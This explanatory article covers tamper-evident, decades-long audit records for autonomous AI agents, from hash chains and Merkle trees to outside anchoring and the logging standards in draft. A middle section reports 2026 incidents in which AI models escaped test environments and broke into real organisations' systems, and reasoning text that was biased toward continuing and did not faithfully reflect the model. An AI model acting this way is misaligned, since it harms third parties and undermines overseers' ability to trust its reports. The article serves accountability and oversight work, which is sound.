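# Tamper-evident records of autonomous systems' decisions, kept for decades

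## Why keep decision records for decades

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of a system's actions and their circumstances, kept so that others can check them. It is needed more when the system is autonomous, meaning that it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Because no official weighed the case, none can later testify about it, and the trail may be the only account of why something happened. Some questions about such a system come up fifteen or even fifty years after the event. To answer them, people need a stored record, grounds to trust it, software that can open it and some way to test the decision it contains.

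Suppose that on 14 March 2035 a housing agency's AI agent (a program built around an AI model that can look things up, fill in forms and send letters by itself) refuses an application for a flat. The applicant gets a letter with a short reason and goes elsewhere. In 2050 a reviewer checks whether the refusal met the standards of 2035. By then the agency may have merged with another, the company behind the model may have closed, and the rules on who qualifies may have changed several times. Nobody who ran the system remembers this letter among the thousands it sent, so the reviewer has to rely almost entirely on the record.

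### Hashes, signatures and tampering

Suppose the record gives the applicant's income as 31,000. The reviewer cannot tell by looking whether that figure was already there in 2035 or was typed in 2041, when a complaint arrived. A hash can help the reviewer check. It is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and any change to the data, even to one digit of the income, almost certainly produces a completely different value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which fit into 64 characters. If the agency computed the hash in 2035 and stored it somewhere safe, the reviewer can compute it again from the file and compare the two values.

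A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that lets others check that some data is unchanged and, unlike a hash, who approved it. But the agency holds the key, so it can sign a doctored version in 2041, and it can also replace any hash stored in its own database. Hashes and signatures protect the reviewer against the agency only if some evidence from 2035 is stored where the agency cannot tamper with it.

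Neither tool stops anyone from changing or deleting the file, but others can detect a later alteration, so engineers call such a record tamper-evident. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody could alter. People in the field use the two terms loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes IBM's AGENTSAFE framework as tying every agent action to a cryptographic chain of evidence and so making the logs "tamper-proof". Such a chain exposes an edit but doesn't block it, and it can't restore a deleted file.

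### What the reviewer has to settle

The reviewer in 2050 faces five questions.

1. Is the record unaltered? Hashes and signatures bear on this one.
2. Is it complete? If the agent queried a tenant-screening database on 14 March and the logging software never captured the reply, every hash will match and the reviewer still won't know why the agent refused.
3. Can the reviewer read it? The program that opens the file may have vanished. The file may open and contain only "reason code 17", with no surviving list of codes.
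4. Can the reviewer test the decision? The record holds the reason the agent gave. Whether the agent would have refused the same application from a different postcode is another matter, and finding out may require running the archived model again.
5. Can others trust the reviewer? The reviewer may work for the agency's successor, or may be an AI system descended from the one under review.

A record can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. A file can be perfectly sealed but unreadable, or readable but missing the decisive step. The reviewer also needs the rules that were in force in 2035, which are easy to forget at the time because everybody has them to hand. Without those rules, the reviewer has no standard for judging the refusal.

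### Harm that nobody notices at first

A single refusal does not look suspicious. The applicant may not learn until the 2040s that others with the same income got flats, and a pattern across a whole district may take even longer to notice. An episode from 2026 shows a similar delay on a scale of months.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests that should have run offline. The earliest incidents dated to April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had known that the test machines had internet access, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

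Anthropic discovered the break-ins by searching stored runs. A run is a single test session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment while a log records its actions for review (Fortune, 2026). On 21 July, Anthropic's rival OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began going through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and within a day it had found all three incidents. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and nobody could have known in April which six to keep.

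This search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic reported in a follow-up in September. The search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and had passed over a batch from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

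The longest delay here was about seven months, so this episode alone can't justify keeping an archive until 2050. It does show that records can matter most for a question nobody was asking when the system made them. It also leaves the reviewer's first question open. Anthropic's July post mentions no hashes or signatures on the transcripts, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word that they are intact and on whatever METR concludes from the wide access Anthropic has agreed to give it.

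### Tools that do not exist yet

Anthropic's interpretation of its own transcripts also changed. In July the company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had kept writing in their reasoning text (the text a model writes before it answers or acts) that everything around them was simulated. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

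Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence they saw and watched whether their actions changed. They also examined the models' activations, the numerical states inside a model as it runs. Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried Anthropic most, behaved much the same when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards the conclusion that let it continue.

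These methods already existed in July, but Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose. A reviewer in 2050 will have methods that nobody can specify today, which is a reason to keep the raw material along with the summary. If Anthropic had kept only its July conclusions, it would have had nothing to reanalyse. The restarts also required the models themselves, not just a transcript.

### Slow drift

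An agent that runs for years accumulates memories, takes in new data and works in changing surroundings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that such an agent may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. Daily monitoring can catch a sudden change, but a gradual one is harder to detect.

Suppose the housing agency decides 10,000 applications a year and refuses 20 per cent of them in 2035, and the refusal rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points a year for no good reason. Chance alone typically moves a yearly rate by about 0.4 points (the standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000, or 0.004) and the difference between two years by nearly 0.6, so one year's rise is too small to distinguish from chance. If the agency deletes its records after three years, it would see a gap of 0.6 points, about what chance produces anyway. If it keeps them for fifteen years, it would see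 a gap of 3 points, roughly five times what chance typically produces.

Such a gap would not prove that the agent was at fault, because applicants may have become poorer or parliament may have tightened the rules. To tell these explanations apart, the reviewer needs each year's applications and rules as well as the totals, so even a long table of annual statistics is a poor substitute for the underlying records.

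### Claims, and promises

Liability is the most ordinary reason to keep records for decades. A commentary for company lawyers on Mondaq, a legal news site, treats the 2026 incidents as a problem of evidence. An agent acts under somebody's authority against a third party, and the resulting record is scattered among parties with different interests in how to read it. The commentary proposes a "reconstruction test", in which a company picks one important agent workflow and tries to establish from records alone what instructions the agent had, which model and configuration ran, which credentials and tools it used, whom it contacted, which actions needed approval, and which records would still be available 90 days later. In the housing case, the question is which records would still be available after fifteen years, which may well exceed any legal retention period. The agency also has an interest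 in keeping them, since a sound record can clear it.

One objection to collecting evidence for this purpose is that an operator who expects its log to be used in court in 2050 has a motive to log less in 2035. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out that aviation separates accident inquiries from inquiries into blame, and that investigators may use what they gather in a major accident inquiry only to improve safety. People speak more openly on those terms. The objection doesn't defeat the case for long retention, but it does make it unwise to let the operator alone decide what to record.

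A more speculative reason is that people may owe some AI systems compensation. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that this may be owed for restrictions imposed on the systems for public safety, and that the case is especially strong once the need for intense safety measures has passed. The paper recommends storing enough information about the most advanced systems to reconstruct them later. Bostrom and Shulman think saving the full state of every instance at every time step would be ideal but probably far too expensive, so they prefer saving each instance's full state when it ends. Failing that, they suggest saving everything needed to derive that state again: the trained model, training data, random seeds and inputs. They think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1 per cent of the budget on this, and they mention historical records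 and the replication of research as side benefits.

Checking old logs for promises is a short step from Bostrom and Shulman's proposal, though they do not discuss it. If a developer in 2035 offers a model some later benefit in return for cooperation, people in 2050 who want to honour the bargain must know what the developer offered, to which model, and whether the model kept its side. They must also know that nobody inserted the promise afterwards, because a forged promise could be worth a lot to whoever controls the supposed beneficiary. Bostrom and Shulman present their proposal very tentatively. Readers who doubt that AI systems have interests can set this argument aside without weakening the housing applicant's claim.

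### From flight recorders to the ethical black box

The idea of fitting a machine with a recorder for later inquiry comes from aviation. Flight data recorders entered service on larger aircraft in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), and modern ones capture more than 1,000 parameters. Road vehicles later got event data recorders, with a standard published in 2004.

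Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, applied the idea to robots and autonomous systems in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). Their device would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that robots without such transparency were unlikely to win public trust. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) stressed recording the successive internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning just before the accident. In the 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues imagined a care robot that wanders about without calling for help while an elderly woman lies on the floor. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the housing applicant is in much the same position.

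Winfield included AIs in his proposal, writing in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that all robots "(and AIs)" should have such a box. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies the idea of an aircraft flight recorder to software agents that use tools, with a tamper-evident trail.

Winfield and colleagues did not design their 2022 draft standard for the reviewer in 2050, and it would not meet that reviewer's needs. The recorder overwrites its oldest entries when its storage is full; in their worked example, it holds 400 records spanning two months. This suits accidents, because investigators know from the crash when to retrieve the recorder. A wrongful refusal gives them no such signal, so the entry for 14 March could be overwritten before anyone complains. Each record ends in a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage but does not protect against deliberate edits,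 because whoever edits the record can compute a new checksum. The standard also makes the field for the robot's decision and its reason optional.

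## What is recorded, and at what point

A reviewer in 2050 would first look up the decision and its reason, which the 2022 robot standard made optional to record. A useful entry for the housing refusal includes both, along with much more. The entry below is fictional and contains a mistake that nobody at the agency noticed in 2035.

| Part of the entry | Content for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 14 March 2035, 10:42:07 UTC; agent "allocations-2"; case 0412 |
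| Delegation | Order by the head of allocations, 6 January 2035: the agent may decide applications for flats of up to three rooms |
| Model and software | Exact model version, with a hash of its weights (the numbers learned in training that, with the code that runs them, determine its behaviour); version of the agent program; settings and random seed |
| Instructions in force | Full text of the agent's instructions, version 31; full text of the allocation rules of 1 February 2035 |
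| Inputs | Application form: income 31,000, household of two, date of birth 3 May 1998 |
| Retrieved documents | Query to the tenant-screening database: same name, date of birth 5 March 1998. Reply: rent arrears of 1,900 in 2032 |
| Proposed action | Refuse, and send the standard letter with reason code 17 ("rent arrears in the past five years") |
| Rule checks | Income rule: pass. Arrears rule: fail. Rule on referring cases to an official: not applicable |
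| Human approval | None; the order of 6 January requires none for refusals over arrears |
| Executed action | The agent sent the letter at 10:42:09 and set the case to "refused" |
| Effect | Another applicant got the flat on 2 April; no appeal by the deadline |

The agent swapped the day and month of birth when it queried the database, so the reply described somebody else's debts. The income rule used the applicant's own figures, but the arrears rule, though it worked correctly, used the other person's. A reviewer can find this error in a minute by comparing the form with the query, provided the agency stored both in full. If it stored only a one-line summary such as "screening check: arrears found", a reviewer could never find the error from the record.

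The proposed and executed actions will usually match. Where they differ, something intervened, perhaps an official or a software fault, and the reviewer knows where to investigate. The action's effect comes weeks later, so the agency has to record it in a new entry linked to the original, because editing the original would look like tampering.

Ordinary logs often lack the delegation line. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that existing audit mechanisms often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task, what the user wanted or how the agent's authority changed. Without that line, the reviewer could establish what the agent did but not whether the agency had authorised it to refuse people.

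Real software would spread all this over several linked entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with seven types of entry, including tool calls, tool responses, decisions and delegations. Every entry must include twelve fields, among them the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action and its outcome. The model's name and the reference to the policy that governed a decision are optional, although a reviewer in 2050 would almost certainly need both.

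Later readers could also misread the outcome field. In Sharif's format, "denied" means that a policy blocked something the agent tried to do. If the agent rejects an applicant and nothing stops it, the decision has the type "reject" and the outcome "success". A reviewer who searches the archive for "denied" would miss every rejected applicant.

### Before or after the action

An entry written after an action can't show that a check came before it. The agency could send the letter first, run the arrears rule later and still produce a log that looks correct. Sharif's March 2026 version did not say when the software must write an entry. Developers who had built on it pointed out the omission, and the August revision fixes this for systems classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Such a system must log the decision to go ahead before it sends a message or changes a database, and it logs the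 result afterwards. If the housing agent crashed at 10:42:08, the reviewer would find an authorisation with no result.

The "pre-execution" label on an entry is only the recorder's claim, though. In Sharif's worked example, a payment of £500, the entry for a sanctions check has that label but also lists the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check ended. This is probably a slip, but Sharif's validation checks would not catch it. An outside timestamp, which the format makes optional, would show that an entry existed by a certain moment. To show that the entry came before the letter, the reviewer also needs independent evidence of when the letter went out, such as the mail provider's log.

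### Four capture points

Logging code inside the agent's program can record the widest range of information, including the instructions, the retrieved documents, the actions the agent considered and dropped, and the reasoning text if the developer supplies it. It misses what happens outside the program, such as whether the letter arrived, and any actions the programmers forgot to log. The agency or its software supplier controls this code, and in a badly designed system the agent can interfere with it too. Sharif warns that an agent that writes its own log could omit or alter entries undetected. He recommends a separate recorder for the top three of his five trust levels, which rank agents by how thoroughly others have verified their identity.

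A gateway is a program through which the agent's tool calls must pass, so it can record each call before forwarding it. In the housing case, it would record the query with the swapped date and the database's reply, word for word. It doesn't record calls that bypass it or how the agent interprets the replies. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That may be true of the software, but the gateway usually belongs to the agency, which has a strong incentive to do both when a lawsuit is likely. AGTP-LOG, a draft submitted in 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has the same weakness. The platform that runs the log signs the entries with a key the agent doesn't have, which prevents the agent from forging its own record but doesn't prevent the platform's operator from doing so.

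A separate recorder may also depend on the agent for part of what it records. In Sharif's payment example, the gateway's entry for the decision includes a hash of the reasoning, a confidence of 0.97 and the number of alternatives considered (two). A gateway that handles only tool calls can't observe any of these, so the agent must have supplied them. The gateway's signature would then show that the agent reported 0.97, but not how it reached that number.

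Logs from the operating system and the network are less detailed. An operating system can log which programs started, which files they opened and which connections they made, while network equipment can log addresses, times and volumes of data. From these logs the agency would learn that the agent's machine exchanged a few kilobytes with the screening company shortly before 10:42:07. It normally couldn't see the swapped date, because the traffic is encrypted. These logs are valuable because they don't rely on the agent's program or the gateway to report accurately. Before the 2026 break-ins, a list of outgoing connections would have shown that the test machines were online, if anyone had read it. Whoever runs the machines controls the logs, and this is often a cloud company with no stake in who gets a flat.

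The screening company has its own record of the query it received and the answer it gave. That record would show the wrong date of birth, and the agency could not quietly correct it. If the two organisations' logs agree, they are much better evidence together than either is alone, because the organisations have different reasons to misreport what happened. But the company doesn't know why the agency asked or what it did with the answer. It may also delete the query after a year, go out of business, or never realise that the record is important.

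The agency can reduce that last dependence in 2035 by asking the company to return a signed copy of each query with its reply and storing that copy in the agency's own entry, so the company doesn't have to survive until 2050. Of the four points, the agent's program and the gateway provide most of the content, and an archive without them would be nearly useless. The other two mainly help the reviewer check whether that content is truthful and complete.

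### Whether to keep the reasoning text

Suppose that before refusing the applicant, the agent wrote that a gap in her employment suggested an illness and that she would probably fall behind with the rent again. The official reason is still arrears, and no other line of the entry contains this reasoning. A reviewer looking for discrimination would want to see what the agent wrote more than anything else in the file.

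Developers and operators have three objections to storing such text. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what drove the decision. It may be private. The applicant might be appalled that a guess about her health will be archived for fifteen years, and the text can mention other applicants as well. It can also be commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use it to train a rival model. A developer worried about this may give the agency only a summary, or nothing at all, which leaves the agency without the full text to archive.

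A system's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, which is a reason to read the text cautiously but a weak reason to delete it. Courts keep the statements of witnesses who turn out to be wrong. A misleading explanation can itself be evidence once someone compares it with the inputs or with new tests, as Anthropic did with Claude's reasoning in 2026. The privacy objection is stronger. It is mostly about who may open the text, so restricting access answers much of it, although the text can still leak even if nobody can open it by accident.

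Sharif keeps only an optional hash of the reasoning, and *Agent Flight Recorder* omits the reasoning text. The hash helps the reviewer in 2050 only if someone has also kept the text.

Sharif's format treats inputs and outputs in the same way. Entries must not contain the raw data, and an operator who wants to keep it for debugging must put it in a separate system linked to the log. The reviewer would find a 64-character hash in place of the query with the swapped date. With luck, a reviewer who knew the query's exact format could hash it with the correct date, find no match, then try the swapped date and find one. Nobody can compute the original data from a hash, but a snoop could use the same method to test guesses about an applicant, so hashing protects short, guessable facts poorly.

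For a review after fifteen years, it is better to keep the full inputs and any available reasoning text in a restricted store and record their hashes in the log. Sharif's format permits this, but the agency then has to preserve two archives and the links between them, and his retention periods cover only the log.

### What the draft standards require

It is unclear whether ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, has been published. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported on 5 June in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. The German standards institute, DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which suggests that the standard has since been published. But a European catalogue still lists the standard,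 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, as a final draft.

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) leaves much to the organisation that applies it. Logs can include inputs, outputs, decisions, snapshots of the system's state and notes added by people. The logging component can be inside or outside the AI system, and external observers can contribute entries. Risk determines which events the system logs, and the technical documentation has to explain and justify the criteria. That documentation belongs in the archive too, because a reviewer can use it to tell whether a gap in the logs was deliberate.

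The required contents mainly concern malfunctions. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, logs must capture error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. In the housing refusal, the database responded, the rules ran and the letter went out, all without error. The draft lists user requests and their outcomes among the triggers for logging, so the refusal would probably be logged, but perhaps with little detail.

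The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and ties logging to the EU AI Act. It is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European standards bodies put out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. The draft counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. This helps make the record complete, because a missing reply from the screening database would be an event that the system could log.

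It uses traceability in a narrower sense than the reviewer does. The logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The housing agent could meet both conditions on 14 March and still refuse someone it should have accepted.

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* has no official standing, since it is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. It expires in February 2027 unless he renews it. He describes it as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for the March version lists no intended status. His claim that the format fits both of the other standards deserves little weight, because he describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency.

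None of the retention rules in these drafts specifies a period of decades. Sharif recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage, with secure backups.

CEN-CENELEC comes closest. If a hazard the provider has identified could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected is unaware of it. For an applicant who learns of the mistake in the 2040s, the logs could have to last well over a decade. But the provider must judge in advance whether a wrongful refusal is irreversible, and nobody in 2035 can tell when an unnoticed harm will be discovered.

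## How hash chains and outside witnesses expose alteration

Suppose the applicant complains in 2041, and an official at the housing agency opens the 2035 entry and notices the swapped date of birth. If he changes the date in the stored query to the applicant's own, the arrears will look like hers and the refusal will look correct. To expose the change, the reviewer in 2050 needs a small piece of evidence from 2035, kept by someone outside the agency.

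### Linking the entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Say the refusal is entry 6 in a log of eight. Entry 7 contains the hash of entry 6, so if the official edits the date, the hash in entry 7 no longer matches. He can correct entry 7, but that changes its hash, so the one stored in entry 8 no longer matches. Once he corrects entry 8 as well, the whole chain is consistent again, because no later entry contains the hash of entry 8.

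The last entry of a chain is unprotected, since no later entry contains its hash. Anyone with access can edit or delete it without leaving a trace. For the same reason, the official can alter any earlier entry if he recomputes every hash from there to the end, which takes a laptop a few seconds. But if a court has had a copy of entry 8's hash since 2035, recomputing won't hide the change, because that hash depends on all eight entries.

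A secret key can make recomputing harder. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a logging machine that shares a starting secret with a trusted machine. The logging machine uses the secret to compute an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the secret with its hash and destroys the old value. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the secret for entry 501. He can't reverse the hash to recover earlier secrets, so he can't forge codes for the first 500 entries. He can delete those entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time the two machines are in contact.

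This method protects a log better against intruders than against its owners. If anyone at the agency copied the starting secret in 2035, the official can use it to forge the whole log in 2041, and fifteen years later it would be hard to prove that nobody had copied it.

Schneier and Kelsey also state that no cryptographic log can protect entries written after an attacker gains control of the recording machine, because the attacker then decides what it writes. If the suspect is the agency itself, this limit applies to the entire log, since the agency has controlled the machine from the start. Outside evidence can then show what the agency had written by a certain day in 2035, but not whether it was true.

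### Checking one entry among a billion

To check entry 6 against a hash of entry 8, the reviewer has to work through everything in between, which becomes impractical when a log has millions of entries. Crosby and Wallach write in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a hash chain might require 800 MB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events. Their prototype, which uses a tree, needs 3 KB.

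A Merkle tree hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes pairs of those results, until a single value, the root, remains. In this tree over eight entries, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together:

```
                       root
               /                 \
          h1234                   h5678
         /     \                 /     \
      h12       h34           h56       h78
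     /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4       h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To check entry 6, the reviewer needs the entry, the root from 2035, and the hashes h5, h78 and h1234, which the agency can supply.

1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with the root.

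If the official changed the date, h6 and every value above it come out different. To hide the change, he would have to find substitutes for the three supplied hashes that still produce the old root, which is infeasible until somebody breaks the hash function. The reviewer doesn't need to read the other seven entries, which is useful when they describe other applicants.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes, and about a billion (2^30) need 30, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, has a public log of comparable size that ended at 144,660,325 entries under a single root.

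An owner who keeps the tree only on their own machine can still rewrite it. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built such a log for AI agents on personal computers, with proofs of 448 bytes (14 hashes) at 10,000 entries. The log is designed to withstand an agent that tries to rewrite its own records, but Zhang concedes that a user with full administrator rights can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. The official in 2041 may well have such rights, or know someone who does.

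### Consistency proofs and forks

A log keeps growing after an outsider has copied its root. Suppose a tenants' association recorded the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries and a different root, and the association wants to know whether the first four are still the same. As a consistency proof, the agency supplies h5678, and the association hashes its own h1234 together with it. If the result equals the new root, the newer log contains the older one unchanged, with additions only at the end.

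Logs don't always have such convenient sizes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of a log that grows from 7 entries to 13. The old root combines the hashes of three blocks: entries 1–4, entries 5–6, and entry 7. The server sends these three hashes, along with the hashes for entry 8, entries 9–12, and entry 13. The client recomputes the old root from the first three hashes and the new root from all six. If both match, the new log begins with the seven old entries. An operator who has edited one of those entries can't produce a valid proof.

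The operator can, however, keep two logs. The agency might show the tenants' association a log with the wrong date of birth and show the reviewer one with the corrected date. The logs are identical up to entry 5 and then diverge, which engineers call a fork or a split view. Each log has an unbroken chain, produces valid proofs, and extends its own earlier versions, so no check on a single log can expose the fork. If the official recomputes the log in 2041 and deletes the original, he also creates a fork, but only one branch remains.

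Forking is laborious because anyone who has seen one branch will accept only later versions of it, so the operator has to maintain the deception permanently. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft on publishing the encryption keys of messaging users, describes a forked view as permanent and easily detectable. It is easy to detect only if people who hold different branches compare them, and an applicant from 2035 and a reviewer in 2050 may never do so.

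Crosby and Wallach make this comparison part of the design. Whoever adds an entry receives a signed root and must immediately pass it on to auditors, who demand proofs that the roots they have collected are consistent with one another. Crosby and Wallach argue that the log isn't tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will audit a particular entry.

The reviewer can make the comparison alone if an outsider recorded the root in 2035. Placing a log's current hash with outsiders is called anchoring. A log whose hashes don't reproduce the anchored root can't be the one the agency anchored, even if it is internally consistent.

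The agency could still cheat by anchoring two different logs in 2035, each with a different outsider, and choosing in 2050 which to present. But it would have to know in 2035 which refusal would cause trouble. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, call documents "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody has the knowledge or the motive to alter them until long after their creation. The housing refusal is one of these, since nobody at the agency noticed the mistake at the time. An operator that does have an early motive to cheat should have to anchor in one agreed place, where a second root for the same day would stand out.

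### Whom the reviewer has to trust

Any anchor moves some trust from the agency to somebody else.

| Where the root goes | Whom the reviewer must trust | How the agency could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority, its clock and its care of the signing key | Get the authority to backdate a hash |
| Newspaper | The libraries that keep old issues | Replace the issue in every library the reviewer might visit |
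| Public transparency log | The log's operator and the people who watch it | Get the operator to fork the log without anyone noticing |
| Independent co-signers | Enough of the co-signers | Get enough of them to sign two histories |
| Public blockchain | The many computers that jointly maintain it | Gain enough control over them to rewrite the past |

A timestamping authority receives a document's hash, adds the date and time, and signs the result without seeing the document. Haber and Stornetta objected that a signature doesn't prevent the authority from deliberately giving a false date. They solved this by including details of the previous customer's request in each certificate and later telling the customer who came next. To backdate a new hash to March 2035, the authority would have to insert it into certificates that other customers already hold. A suspicious reviewer can ask the next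 customer for a certificate, then the customer after that. The authority could then cheat only by inventing a chain of fake certificates so long that the reviewer gives up.

Haber and Stornetta also propose a scheme without a central authority. The document's hash selects a set of participants in a way nobody can control, and each participant selected signs the hash and the date. If half of all participants are corrupt and 64 must sign, a forger needs about 2^64 attempts (18 billion billion) to find a hash that selects only accomplices.

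The linked certificates help only while other customers keep theirs, which is doubtful after fifteen years. Publishing hashes in a newspaper largely removes this dependence. The 1991 paper doesn't propose this, but Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used the paper's ideas since 1995, and shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*. A newspaper has room for only a few hashes, but one hash can cover many documents. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company collect the hashes of each day's documents in a log and submit only the log for timestamping. The housing agency could do the same with one root a day.

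#### Public logs and co-signers

The best-known public log system is Certificate Transparency. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and an attacker with a wrongly issued certificate can impersonate the site. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe logs that publish certificates so that anyone can notice suspect ones and audit the logs. They want browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. Let's Encrypt submits every certificate it issues, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, updated in September 2026.

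Such a log is useful only if someone reads it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that monitors Rekor, a public log of software signatures. The tool alerts developers when a new signature appears for their package, so they can quickly find out if someone else has signed in their name. Website owners and developers have an obvious reason to watch these logs, but it is less clear who would watch a housing agency's daily roots. A reviewer can still use the roots years later if copies survive.

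An anchor in a public log may not be there in 2050, because operators retire logs after honest mistakes and routinely close old ones. In September 2025, the log operator IPng retired a Certificate Transparency log after a software bug put incorrect data into two entries. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the closure of some of Let's Encrypt's old logs.

Independent co-signers, called witnesses, protect against a log operator who forks the log, showing different versions to different readers. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains the procedure. The log sends a witness its latest root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only after checking that the new version extends the last one it signed. The witness doesn't judge the contents, so it would sign a log full of wrongful refusals.

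A single honest witness can establish that the log it saw only ever grew. To rule out a fork, the reviewer needs signatures from a quorum. If the reviewer requires signatures from eight of 15 witnesses, any two groups of eight share at least one witness, so the agency can present two histories only if at least one witness signed both. If the reviewer requires 12 signatures, at least nine witnesses would have to sign both histories.

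Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold fifteen dedicated witness devices. These are less independent than fifteen separately run witnesses would be, because a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it. Transparency.dev wants more organisations to run witnesses. On a separate page about the team's other witnesses, it describes a production service as still in preparation.

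The agency could start without such a network. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines regularly send each other their latest hashes and record what they receive. If twenty housing agencies did this and an official rewrote one agency's log, it would no longer match the hashes the others had recorded. The agencies might have similar interests, so it would be wise to include a tenants' association or a court.

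#### Blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares it with timestamping authorities, transparency logs and plain signed hashes, and argues that only a blockchain works when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. The applicant, for example, never agreed to the agency's choice of timestamping authority.

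This advantage is limited because the reviewer must still know which records on the blockchain are the agency's. The design has the operator publish that information separately, for instance in a signed document, and someone has to preserve the document until 2050 and vouch for it. The paper also acknowledges that a log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. A public agency could name several outside witnesses in its rules in 2035, and an applicant would have little reason to reject all of them.

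### The Agent Flight Recorder

The same paper, from September 2026, measures what each layer of protection adds. Its prototype intercepts an AI agent's tool calls and records what the agent proposed, which rules it was checked against, who approved it, what ran and what changed, along with the sources, code and delegation behind each call. The entries form a hash chain. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and hashes its root together with the value from the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The resulting 32-byte hash goes onto a blockchain.

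The contents stay elsewhere. With the optional encryption, each entry has its own key, so the agency could show a reviewer the applicant's entry without exposing anyone else's.

The researchers tested five configurations, each adding one layer. A simulated agent made 10,000 tool calls, and the researchers then tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Configuration | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
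|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| With blockchain anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

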